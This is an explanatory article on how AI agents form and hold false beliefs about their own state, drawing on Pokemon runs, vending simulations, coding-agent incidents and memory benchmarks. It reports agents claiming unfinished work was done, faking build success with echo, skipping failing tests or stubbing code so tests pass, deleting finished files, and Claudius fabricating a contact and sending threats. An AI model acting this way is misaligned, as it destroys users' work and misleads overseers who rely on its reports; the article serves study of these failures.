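| Summaries | Earlier turns | A new one every 100 turns, with further compression every 1,000 |
| Goals | The model | Whenever the model revised them |
| Map | The game's memory | As the player explored |
| Criticism | A second instance of Gemini | Every 25 turns |

Zhang's *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) explains that each summary replaced the messages it covered, so the model could not later check a summary against the original events. There were three main goals, along with plans for things like exploration and emergencies. The second instance of Gemini, the critic, was supposed to point out mistakes such as invented facts. It also suggested what to do next, but Zhang warns that this advice could often be wrong because it came from the critic's training rather than a guide to the game.

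### The search for the tea

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants TEA, an item that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue.

Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded several times that it needed the TEA. According to Google's report, it spent "many, many hours" trying to find the item or give it to the guard. The model had apparently learned about the TEA from text about the game's remakes, and the information was true of those games but not of the one it was playing. This led to an error in the model's estimate of its own state when it decided its next task was to find the TEA.

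Google uses the term *context poisoning* for false information about the game getting into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries. The model can then pursue an impossible or irrelevant goal for a long time. In one example, it planned to walk in and out of a house to make a guard outside move. It also sometimes let all its creatures faint on purpose instead of trying to walk out, because the game then returns the player to a healing centre, though it also takes half their money.

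*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on the report, emphasises the goals list. A false goal determines what the agent does next, while a false statement in a summary is one piece of information among many.

### Why the belief survived

A false entry is harder to remove when there are several copies. Suppose each rewriting of the notes has a 50% chance of dropping each copy of a false statement. A single copy has only a 3% chance of surviving five rewritings. But if the statement appears in the goals, the summary and the critic's advice, and any surviving copy restores the others, it disappears only when one rewriting drops all three. If the drops are independent, that has a 12.5% chance of happening at each rewriting, so the statement has a 51% chance of surviving five.

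The critic might have caught the mistake, but it was another instance of the same model and read the same context. Its training could lead it to the same mistake about the tea, or it could accept the goal because it was already in the notes. The critic was a dependent check, like the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot. Google attributes some of the fixations partly to the critic.

The game data were an external anchor, but they could not easily disprove this belief. The guard was thirsty in both versions. The model would expect an inventory without tea if it hadn't found the tea yet, and a failed search could mean that the tea was somewhere else.

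Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the tea exists and considers 20 hiding places equally likely. After searching ten of them and finding nothing, it should still be about 90% sure, and after 19, about 49% sure. If a summary keeps the goal but leaves out the places searched, the agent may start again at 95%. The harness's map counted visits to each location, which gave some evidence of how thoroughly the player had searched, but the model still had to connect those counts with its goal.

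A better test was to buy a drink and give it to the guard. He would let the player through if the model was wrong about the tea and still block the way if it was right.

Google observed that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions rather than form new plans. This resembles self-conditioning, but Google calls the observation anecdotal, and nobody edited the history to test whether it caused the repetition.

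### From 813 hours to 406

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished its first run on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. Its second run began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours. For that run, Zhang told the model to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard its knowledge of events, item locations and where creatures appear. Google thinks this at least partly worked, because the model avoided several false beliefs from other versions. The instruction may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few important places.

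The new prompt cannot explain the whole improvement. The second run used a newer version of the model and had the finished harness from the start. During the first run, Zhang was still developing the harness and added a tool for boulder puzzles after the model had solved two of the four in one cave. He also told the model that it had to talk to a certain opponent twice to get a key, and The Decoder reports that he limited its use of escape items. He made no such interventions in the second run.

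Later results show how much the model itself matters. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang describes running the two models against each other in his harness, this time in Pokémon Crystal. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*.

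Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed by June 2026. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model used a minimal harness that supplied screenshots, so it had much less help than Gemini had in 2025. In FireRed the guard does want tea, so the belief that misled Gemini would have been correct there.

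*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in under a week in September 2026. Jev chose from a list of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it past dead ends. Its time is not directly comparable with Gemini's. *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on Pokémon Red, stresses that results depend strongly on the harness. Finishing the game also does not show how often an agent's notes were wrong.

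### A simulated vending machine

A business, unlike the tea search, has a bank balance that the agent can check directly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It orders products from suppliers by email and sets prices, while a second agent does the physical work, such as moving stock into the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

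The agent's context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent can save notes outside it. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task for comparison. The table shows some of the results, with average days in the last two columns.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
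| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | Did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The models responded to failure differently, but the original mistake was usually the same. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods did not arrive until later that day, so the second agent reported an error. The first agent often looked for some other explanation instead of waiting for the delivery email or checking the inventory again, and it rarely recovered.

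Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory only once, before the goods arrived. It relied on that outdated result for the rest of the run, accusing the supplier of keeping its money and sending increasingly extreme legal threats. One email complained of 77 consecutive days of fees, though the goods had been available for most of that time.

In a run of about 18 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the delivery mistake and also misremembered the rules, thinking the business would fail after ten days without sales. It then announced that the business had closed. The $2 fee continued, which was evidence that the business was still open, but the model concluded that someone was stealing the money and tried to report the theft to the FBI. It read the external anchor correctly, listing $24 in fees and $476 remaining, but interpreted it through a false belief, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s second officer dismissed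 reports that did not fit his estimate of the ship's position.

Gemini 1.5 Pro described itself as down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money. It had a tool for checking its balance throughout.

An agent could recover from this kind of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, then hundreds of messages later noticed that the delivery email had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

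### Was a full memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its memory filled up. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, so they concluded that long input alone could not explain the failures.

That figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation for the other eight is 0.81. Even that correlation does not show that a full memory causes failure, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day will tend to fill its memory later and fail later.

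The individual failures are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped making sales well before their memory filled. The agents that made the delivery mistake remembered the expected date and acted on it, so forgetting wasn't the cause. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of sales and stock each day but never retrieved one. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped it reason.

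### A real shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a real shop. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, which had developed Vending-Bench, supplied the goods and physical labour. Claudius kept notes on balances and expected cash flow because the full history would not fit in its context.

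The shop lost money. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking the cost. After an employee questioned its discounts, Claudius announced it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons.

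The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees reminded it that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries in person, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its instructions had described it as a "digital agent" from the start.

Claudius then realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. After giving this explanation to employees, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person, but the false meeting remained in its notes.

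Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered. Claudius had been told it was using email when it was actually using the messaging service Slack, which might have contributed to its confusion.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius was also instructed to check prices and delivery times with research tools before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among its most effective changes, though the newer models, other tools and customers who had tired of demanding discounts may also have helped.

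A second agent acting as chief executive helped less. It cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but tripled the number of refunds. It also approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

Claudius also remained easy to mislead about its own organisation. During a vote to name the chief executive agent, one employee claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for one name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. It then announced that the colleague who had suggested the name was the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to intervene.

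### Coherent plans without action

Since then, developers have made business simulations longer and more complex. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that Vending-Bench 2 covers a full year and that several agents compete in a related test. For *CoffeeBench* (2026), Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues built an economy with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model runs one roaster for 90 days, and other language models run the remaining five firms.

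In the first version of the test, GPT-5.5 did best, earning an average of $3,109 over three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost $630. On about 40 of the 90 days, it did nothing except wait for the next day. Its long idle periods began on day 25, 26 or 66 and lasted until the end of the run. Sugiura and colleagues call this *idle-drift*, because the model kept writing coherent assessments and plans but did nothing to carry them out.

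On day 26 of one run, the model listed its cash and stock and described the business as operating at "peak efficiency". It planned to spend the remaining 64 days carrying out its strategy, but then waited. Unlike the agent in the delivery mistake, which acted on a false belief, this model may have had most of the facts right, but it failed to act.

A coherent assessment can still be wrong. The model reported $13,225 in cash, less than the $15,000 it had started with. Stock and unpaid invoices might have made up the difference, but the balance alone did not show that the business was succeeding, and waiting cost $30 a day. Comparing each assessment with the simulator's records would show whether the model had misjudged the business or had assessed it correctly and still failed to act.

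Sugiura and colleagues do not know the cause. They suggest that the growing context may have changed the model's behaviour, or that the model may have been trying to save tokens. In the day 26 passage, the model wrote that it had used about 103,000 of 200,000 tokens. The harness summarised the history only when it exceeded 160,000 tokens. The researchers had also disabled or minimised reasoning in all the models to save time and money.

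A later version of CoffeeBench tested newer models with reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 earned $5,040 at its highest effort setting, where it took an average of 772 actions besides waiting, and lost $543 at its lowest, where it took 209. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse with more effort, earning $4,164 at its lowest setting and losing $210 at its high one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369.

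The newer agents could save files for the whole run. Claude Opus 5.5 kept a list of payments due and forecast that its cash would fall to about $550 on day 19, so it decided to stop paying invoices before they were due. GPT-6 Astra wrote a script that fetched current information about the business, accepted offers above a minimum price and paid invoices when they were due. The script did not rely on old notes for the balance or the invoices, but its minimum prices could still become outdated.

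## Coding agents that misjudged what they had done

The agents in the vending-machine test assumed that goods had arrived because the delivery date had come. A coding agent can make the same mistake about a command it ran seconds ago. It edits files and runs programs on a real computer, and it chooses each step based on its estimate of what the earlier steps did.

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, when a folder of his files disappeared. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reported that the agent had overwritten all but one of the files, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the same account. But Gupta later found the files elsewhere on his disk, according to a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage.

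### The missing folder

Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent then took these steps:

1. It found that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, and chose another approach.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create the new folder. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, which should have been Gupta's desktop.
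3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder.
4. It listed the old folder. The files had gone but the subfolders were still there, so it tried to move those separately.
5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its changes. The agent could not find the files either, and told him "I have lost your data".

Gupta concluded in his published analysis that step 2 had almost certainly failed. Without a destination folder, he argued, Windows would have renamed each file "anuraag_xyz project" instead of moving it. Each file would have overwritten the previous one, leaving only the last.

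Commenters on frontpage found problems with this explanation. The last file should still have been on the desktop under its new name, but the agent's output showed no such file. One commenter said Windows refuses to move several files to a destination that does not exist, and another said it creates the folder. Neither behavior would overwrite anything. Gupta had also warned that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

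The last comment in the discussion quotes Gupta's update to his bug report. He had found the files in the top-level folder of his C drive, and he apologised for the alarm. He wrote that Gemini's responses, and later analysis by Gemini and Claude, had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole".

`mkdir` may therefore not have failed. Nobody in the discussion quotes an error message from it, and one commenter inferred from this that the command had worked but had created the folder in an unexpected place. This would happen if the software ran the command from a different starting folder. From `C:\work`, for example, the two dots lead to the top of the C drive instead of the desktop. Users of Cursor, another coding tool, have run into a similar fault. In a forum thread titled *Cursor unable to read files and writes code to C:\Users\Vinoj\AppData\Local\Programs\cursor\{project_directory}*, Cursor's staff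 suspected that the agent was working out file locations from the program's installation folder. Nobody has confirmed the cause in Gupta's case.

The agent's conclusions can now be compared with what Gupta found:

| Agent's conclusion | Its evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The files are in the new folder on the desktop | Apparently no error, and the old folder had no files left | Wrong |
| Creating the folder "likely failed silently" | Gupta could not find the folder | Unconfirmed |
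| The files are in an unknown location | Gupta could not find the folder | Right |
| The data is lost | It could not search outside its project folder | Wrong |

The agent first concluded that its commands had worked because it saw no errors, and later concluded that the files no longer existed because it could not find them. It had only reread the same commands before confessing, though its confession sounded like the result of an investigation. Gupta could have checked whether the files still existed by searching the whole disk for one of their names, which the agent could not do.

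### Reading back a change

*Read-after-write verification* means reading the affected files or data after a change and comparing them with what the change should have produced. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta complained that the agent never did this after creating the folder.

It did make half of such a check when it listed the old folder after the move. That confirmed that the files had left but not that they had arrived. A complete check would also have tested whether

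files now in the new folder = files there before + files moved

and whether the names and sizes matched. A safer method is to copy the files, compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals. If the copies end up in the wrong place, the comparison fails while the originals are still there.

How well the check would have worked on Gupta's computer depends on what went wrong. If `mkdir` had failed, listing the desktop would have shown that the folder was missing before the agent moved anything. If the folder was in the wrong place, a listing that used the same two dots might have shown that same wrong place, with the folder in it. That would be a dependent check, like the one in the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot. Listing the desktop by its full address, starting from the drive letter, would have avoided this problem.

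The agent also said that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder, yet its commands had moved files out of that folder. An agent cannot verify its work if it can move files to a location it cannot read. The harness should let it read the destination or block the move.

Each check takes time, and its output takes up space in the context. If p is the chance that a change fails without an error, q the chance that the check would catch the failure, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of checking, the check is worth making when

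p × q × L > c

If a two-second check catches every silent failure and each catch saves an hour, checking every change saves time on average when more than one change in 1,800 fails silently. An agent making hundreds of small, reversible edits could check them in batches, but it should check before any step that would destroy the only copy of something.

A faulty reading tool can mislead even a careful agent. In *Glob file search returns zero results when target_directory is on another drive*, Cursor's staff confirmed that its file search could return nothing on Windows when the files were on a different drive from the main project. An agent that had saved a file correctly could search for it, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the save had failed. Cursor's other reading tools still worked because they accessed files differently, so checking with one of them would have exposed the error.

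Reading a file back confirms only that it contains what the agent wrote. If the agent deletes the wrong function, the file will match the edit the agent intended, but the program will still be broken. To catch that, the agent has to run the program or its tests and read the result.

Some agents treat their own statements as test results. One user on frontpage described an agent that could not run a program because the computer had no display. The agent then used the `echo` command, which only prints the text it is given, to report that the build had succeeded. The build may have worked, but the printed message was not evidence that it had.

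The opposite mistake, treating finished work as unfinished, can be just as destructive. Another user gave Claude a list of tasks, and it started on one that was already ticked off. It deleted all the files in the database folder and began writing new ones. When the user asked why, Claude replied that it had seen the files and deleted them because it thought it was supposed to do the task. It had not recognised them as the finished work.

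Undo commands help only if the agent correctly identifies what to undo. Gemini's attempts to restore Gupta's files failed because it had no accurate record of where they were. A harness can instead save a copy of the project before each step, somewhere the agent cannot change it, so that recovery does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

### Fifteen days of missing reasoning in Claude Code

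Gemini misjudged the results of its commands, but the harness can also make an agent lose track of its own work. This happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three separate changes, one of which removed the model's earlier reasoning during a session.

Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and the harness normally sends that reasoning back to it on every later turn, so it has a record of why it made each edit. To save money and time, Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of the processed text and discards it after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, the system had to process the whole history again. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to shorten this history by clearing old reasoning once, when the session resumed.

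Because of a bug, the harness cleared the earlier reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The table shows which reasoning from after the break reached the model, assuming each turn produced one block.

| Turn after the break | Intended | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| First | None yet | None yet |
| Second | Turn 1 | Turn 1 |
| Third | Turns 1 and 2 | Turn 2 |
| Tenth | Turns 1 to 9 | Turn 9 |

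If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the harness removed even the reasoning from the current turn. Claude could still see what it had done, but often not why. Suppose it had decided to leave a file alone because another program relied on the file's format. A few turns later, it could see that it had opened the file and left it unchanged, but without the reason, it might then edit the file. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

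The missing reasoning triggered no warning because a conversation with some reasoning removed is still a valid input, and the model had no list of what should have been there. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, stresses that the faults were in the harness, not the models. The damage from such a fault can still depend on the model, as the earlier experiments with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 suggest.

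Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after introducing it. Finding and confirming the cause had taken more than a week. The change that caused the bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version.

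The other two changes made the problem harder to diagnose. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed that change on 7 April. On 16 April it told the model to keep its text short, then withdrew the instruction four days later after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The caching bug cannot explain the first complaints, because Anthropic began investigating them in early March, before the bug existed.

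Anthropic found the faults through users' complaints and reproducible examples. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims. The audit could detect a change in behaviour, but measuring the effect of each of the three causes separately would require comparing sessions with and without it.

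The bug had a side effect that could be measured without judging the quality of Claude's work. Removing reasoning on each turn changed the text, so the system could no longer reuse its cached copy. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. An alarm for repeated cache misses in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug sooner.

A direct test would move the session's clock forward by more than an hour, continue for several turns and compare the reasoning sent to the model with the reasoning it had produced. A test that stopped after the first resumed turn would pass, because clearing the old reasoning at that point was correct. The mapping filter that seemed sound for 3,000 steps also passed because its test ended too early.

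Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 missed it. The company plans to give its automated reviewer more of the surrounding code and to have more staff use the public version.

### Reports that the work is finished

A wrong estimate does more harm when the agent reports it to someone who relies on it. One user on frontpage said Gemini often claimed to have made changes it had not made, and applied them only when told they were missing. Such anecdotes show that false reports happen, but not how often. To measure their frequency, an experimenter has to compare each report with the files or database at the end of the run.

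The rate also depends on what the experimenter divides by. Imagine 100 runs in which the agent finishes the task and says so in 60, fails but claims success in 30, and fails and admits it in 10:

| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a run end in a false claim? | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| How often is a claim of success false? | 30 / 90 | 33% |
| How often does a failing agent claim success? | 30 / 40 | 75% |

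A user deciding whether to trust a finished report needs the second figure, while a developer checking whether an agent admits failure needs the third. An agent that rarely fails can score well on the first two figures and still conceal most of its failures.

In Pakhomov and colleagues' planning task, 37% of the runs that agents declared finished contained a wrong value. That is a rate of the second kind, while the 10–25% in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* is closer to the third, so the lower figure does not mean the agents in that study were more honest. Many of the agents in the planning task may also have had no sign that anything was wrong.

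The experimenter also needs to check the end state with a separate set of tests that the agent cannot change. Users in the frontpage discussion complained of agents that marked failing tests to be skipped, or replaced parts of a program with stand-ins until the tests checked only the stand-ins. The remaining tests then all pass, although the program does not work.

### Not knowing and not saying

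A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an agent cannot finish part of a task because a file is missing, and its final report does not mention the file. The developer then adds an instruction to list every obstacle, and such omissions become much rarer.

That improvement would suggest that the agent often had the information but did not report it, since a general instruction does not identify the missing file. But the instruction could also prompt the agent to look again and notice something it had overlooked.

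Agents often admit a mistake as soon as a user challenges them. The challenge is new evidence that something is wrong, so the admission doesn't show that the agent had known all along, although one commenter on frontpage read it that way. An agent that tends to agree with its user may also confess to a mistake it never made. Gemini told Gupta that it had lost his data, although the files still existed.

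A better test controls what the agent can learn. The experimenter removes a file the agent needs, then has the tool return a clear error in one set of runs and a normal-looking result in another. If the agent reports success in the first set, it may have overlooked the error in its context, whereas in the second it may have had no way to know the file was missing.

To find out, the experimenter copies the run just before the final report. One copy writes the report as usual, and the other answers a neutral question, such as "Which of these files could you open?", without tools, so it cannot check the files again. The experimenter also asks this question in runs where no file was missing, to see how often the agent reports a problem that did not exist.

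Suppose 40 of 100 reports leave out the missing file. In copies of those 40 runs, the agent names the missing file in 30 and says it opened every file in the other 10. If it almost never names a missing file in runs where none was missing, then in most of the 30 it had the information and left it out of the report. In the other 10, its estimate was wrong. Instructing the agent to list every obstacle may help with the 30, but the 10 require a check of the files themselves.

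Even the 30 omissions may not have been deliberate deception. The agent may have thought the missing file was unimportant or wanted to keep the report short. The instruction that Anthropic withdrew in April limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic measured its effect on coding quality, not on omissions, but a limit like that could lead an agent to leave out a warning. An experimenter could test this by running the same tasks with and without the limit and counting the obstacles mentioned in the reports.

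## Memory systems that keep outdated or wrong facts

A coding agent's mistaken belief about a file usually matters only until the task ends, but an assistant with long-term memory may use the same entries for months while the facts behind them change. For example, an assistant is acting on stale state if it keeps sending parcels to a user's old address after the user has moved, even though the new address is also in its memory. Each address was correct when the assistant saved it, so neither entry looks wrong on its own.

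### A test that separates outdated answers from other errors

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* introduces StateMemBench, a set of 234 simulated conversations about shopping, personal finance and research projects. The 190 short ones have about 165 turns each and end with one question. The 44 long ones have about 600 turns each and end with a three-part question. Counting each part separately, there are 322 questions.

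Each conversation starts as a list of events, such as setting a rule, changing a value or cancelling a decision. A program replays the events in sequence to compute the right answer. The researchers also wrote simple programs that each make one typical mistake, such as trusting the value that comes up most often or repeating an old total without recalculating it. An event list is a useful trap if at least one of these programs gives a different answer from the full replay. A language model then turns the events into dialogue, and another program checks that every necessary fact appears in the right session.

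In one shopping conversation, a change to one number should change another:

| Session | What the user says | Packs a week | Correct two-week total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wants 10 snack packs every week | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | Works out that two weeks need 20 packs | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | Cuts the order to 7 packs a week | 7 | 14 |
| After 15 | Asks how many packs to order for a two-week school trip | 7 | 14 |

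The right answer is 14, but the only two-week total that anyone has stated is 20.

For every question, the researchers prepared three or four possible answers, which the agent never sees. One is right, one is stale, and the rest are plausible errors. The agent replies in its own words, and a judge model matches the reply to the list when the wording alone doesn't make the match clear. An answer of 20 counts as stale, and an answer that matches nothing on the list counts as a different failure.

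This separation matters because a system can avoid stale answers by remembering almost nothing. When the memory system LightMem ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gave the stale answer to only 15% of the questions, but the right answer to only 1%. The researchers suspect their set-up may have contributed to its low score.

Always choosing the latest number would not work either, because in some conversations a later remark mentions a different number while the earlier one still holds.

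The wording of a question can also push a model towards the old answer. In one example, a user has a rule that small bonuses stay in a current account and large ones go into a retirement account. After a small bonus, the user suggests paying into the retirement account "like last time". *STALE* (2026), a separate test with 400 scenarios, finds that models are very easily misled by questions worded as if outdated information were still true. It also finds that a model may recognise that a memory is outdated and still not apply the new fact.

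StateMemBench is difficult by design. For most scenarios, the researchers required that a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, give the stale answer in at least three of five attempts. The scores are therefore useful for comparing memory systems, but not for estimating how often stale state occurs in ordinary use.

### Errors with every fact supplied

The researchers therefore also looked for the problem in LongMemEval, an existing set of questions about long chat histories. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash every session it needed, so failed searches could not cause its errors. It answered 36 of 306 questions wrongly. Judge models from two families both attributed 16 of the 36 to stale or incomplete state.

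Human annotators blamed stale or incomplete state less often than the judge did. Two people reviewed 12 failures from several benchmarks, half of them cases that the judge models had disputed. The judge had attributed six of the 12 to this cause, while one annotator attributed one to it and the other attributed three. In some cases the agent had named a person when the question asked for a date, which both annotators considered a different kind of error. The 16 failures are therefore best read as an upper limit.

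One of the 16 concerned a user with three fish tanks. The smallest, which the user had set up for a friend's child, came up once in a question about plants. The user later asked how many tanks they had, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid", and the model answered two. The model overlooked a fact rather than using an outdated one, so the paper's category is broader than stale state in the strict sense.

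Reasoning before answering did not improve accuracy on 50 LongMemEval questions. The model scored 84% without reasoning first and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### StateMem and its dependency graph

The paper's own memory system, StateMem, stores a conversation as *state units*. Each unit is a short statement with its source, its importance and links to any units it depends on. After every turn, a language model extracts new units and marks the old ones that the turn has replaced. StateMem keeps the replaced units but no longer gives them to the model that answers questions. The links form a dependency graph, which an ordinary program uses to find units that may now be wrong.

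For the snack packs, this works as follows:

1. Unit A records 10 packs a week.
2. Unit B records 20 packs for two weeks and links to A.
3. In session 15, unit C records 7 packs a week and replaces A.
4. The program follows the link from B to A and flags B for rechecking.
5. When the question arrives, the model sees C, the flag on B and an instruction to recalculate flagged values. It can then work out 7 × 2 = 14.

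With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem's accuracy was 0.363. The best alternative, which searches for passages similar in meaning to the question, scored 0.205, and the model scored 0.149 when given the whole conversation. StateMem still gave the stale answer to 49% of the questions, compared with 64% for the model with the whole conversation. On the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 0.233 and the best alternative 0.224, which is no real difference.

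Marking replaced units accounted for most of the gain on DeepSeek, raising accuracy from 0.174 to 0.298. Overall accuracy was slightly higher without the dependency graph, at 0.373, because in long conversations the graph also caused the system to treat values that were still correct as doubtful. The graph did raise Qwen's accuracy on recalculated numbers, from 0.139 to 0.208.

The researchers built the test around the same mistakes that StateMem counters, so they treat its lead on that test as an upper bound. On the full LongMemEval with DeepSeek, StateMem scored 0.656, while using the whole history scored 0.666. StateMem did much better on questions about dates and the order of events, scoring 0.624 against 0.391.

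### Structure or just more text?

A memory system might improve answers just by giving the model more text. To test this, the researchers condensed StateMem's rules into a single prompt that works with any memory system. The model receives the whole conversation along with whatever the memory system retrieved. It first writes up to 250 words tracing how each relevant value changed, then answers under rules such as "later supersedes earlier" and a requirement to recalculate derived numbers.

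The control prompt has the same material and word limit, but the task is only to summarize the relevant information. The table shows accuracy on 60 StateMemBench questions with Mem0, a widely used memory system.

| Method | Qwen-3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 alone | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Mem0 with the control prompt | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| Mem0 with the state-tracing prompt | 56.7% | 71.7% |

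The tracing and rules accounted for nearly all of Qwen's improvement. They added 15 points for DeepSeek, but most of its improvement came from having the conversation and summarising it. Across six memory and search systems, the tracing and rules added 15 to 32 points on StateMemBench. On LongMemEval, they still helped Qwen but changed DeepSeek's score by no more than 5 points in either direction.

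The single prompt also did better than the full StateMem system, scoring at least 57% against StateMem's 28% on the same questions with Qwen. If the whole conversation fits in the context, it seems better to work out the current state when a question arrives than to update it after every turn. A stored state should be more useful for histories that do not fit, but StateMemBench's conversations are too short to test this, at about 15,000 tokens or less.

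### Wrong lessons that come back

Besides keeping facts that have become outdated, an agent can save a lesson that was never true, and its later runs may then appear to support it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen tries to heat an egg without picking it up first. The microwave does nothing, so the agent saves the lesson that the microwave is broken. On the next task it uses the stove and succeeds, then reviews the record of that run and saves a second lesson, to heat food on the stove. If somebody deletes the first lesson, the second one and the record it came from remain, so the agent still never tries the microwave.

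Wang and colleagues' remedy, *Anti-Persistence*, stores the raw record and outcome of each run, but no lessons drawn from them. For a new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, such as steps to copy, a plan or mistakes to avoid. It chooses based on how well each option worked on similar tasks. It discards any guidance after the task.

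They tested this with three open models on household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives average success over the nine combinations of model and task type.

| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Raw records and lessons | 49.3% |
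| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with none. But adding stored lessons to raw records made them perform worse.

In a more direct experiment, agents all wrote guidance in the same way and differed only in whether they kept it. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which completed 96.0% when it discarded the guidance and 92.7% when it kept it. Both models also did better at shopping when they discarded the guidance.

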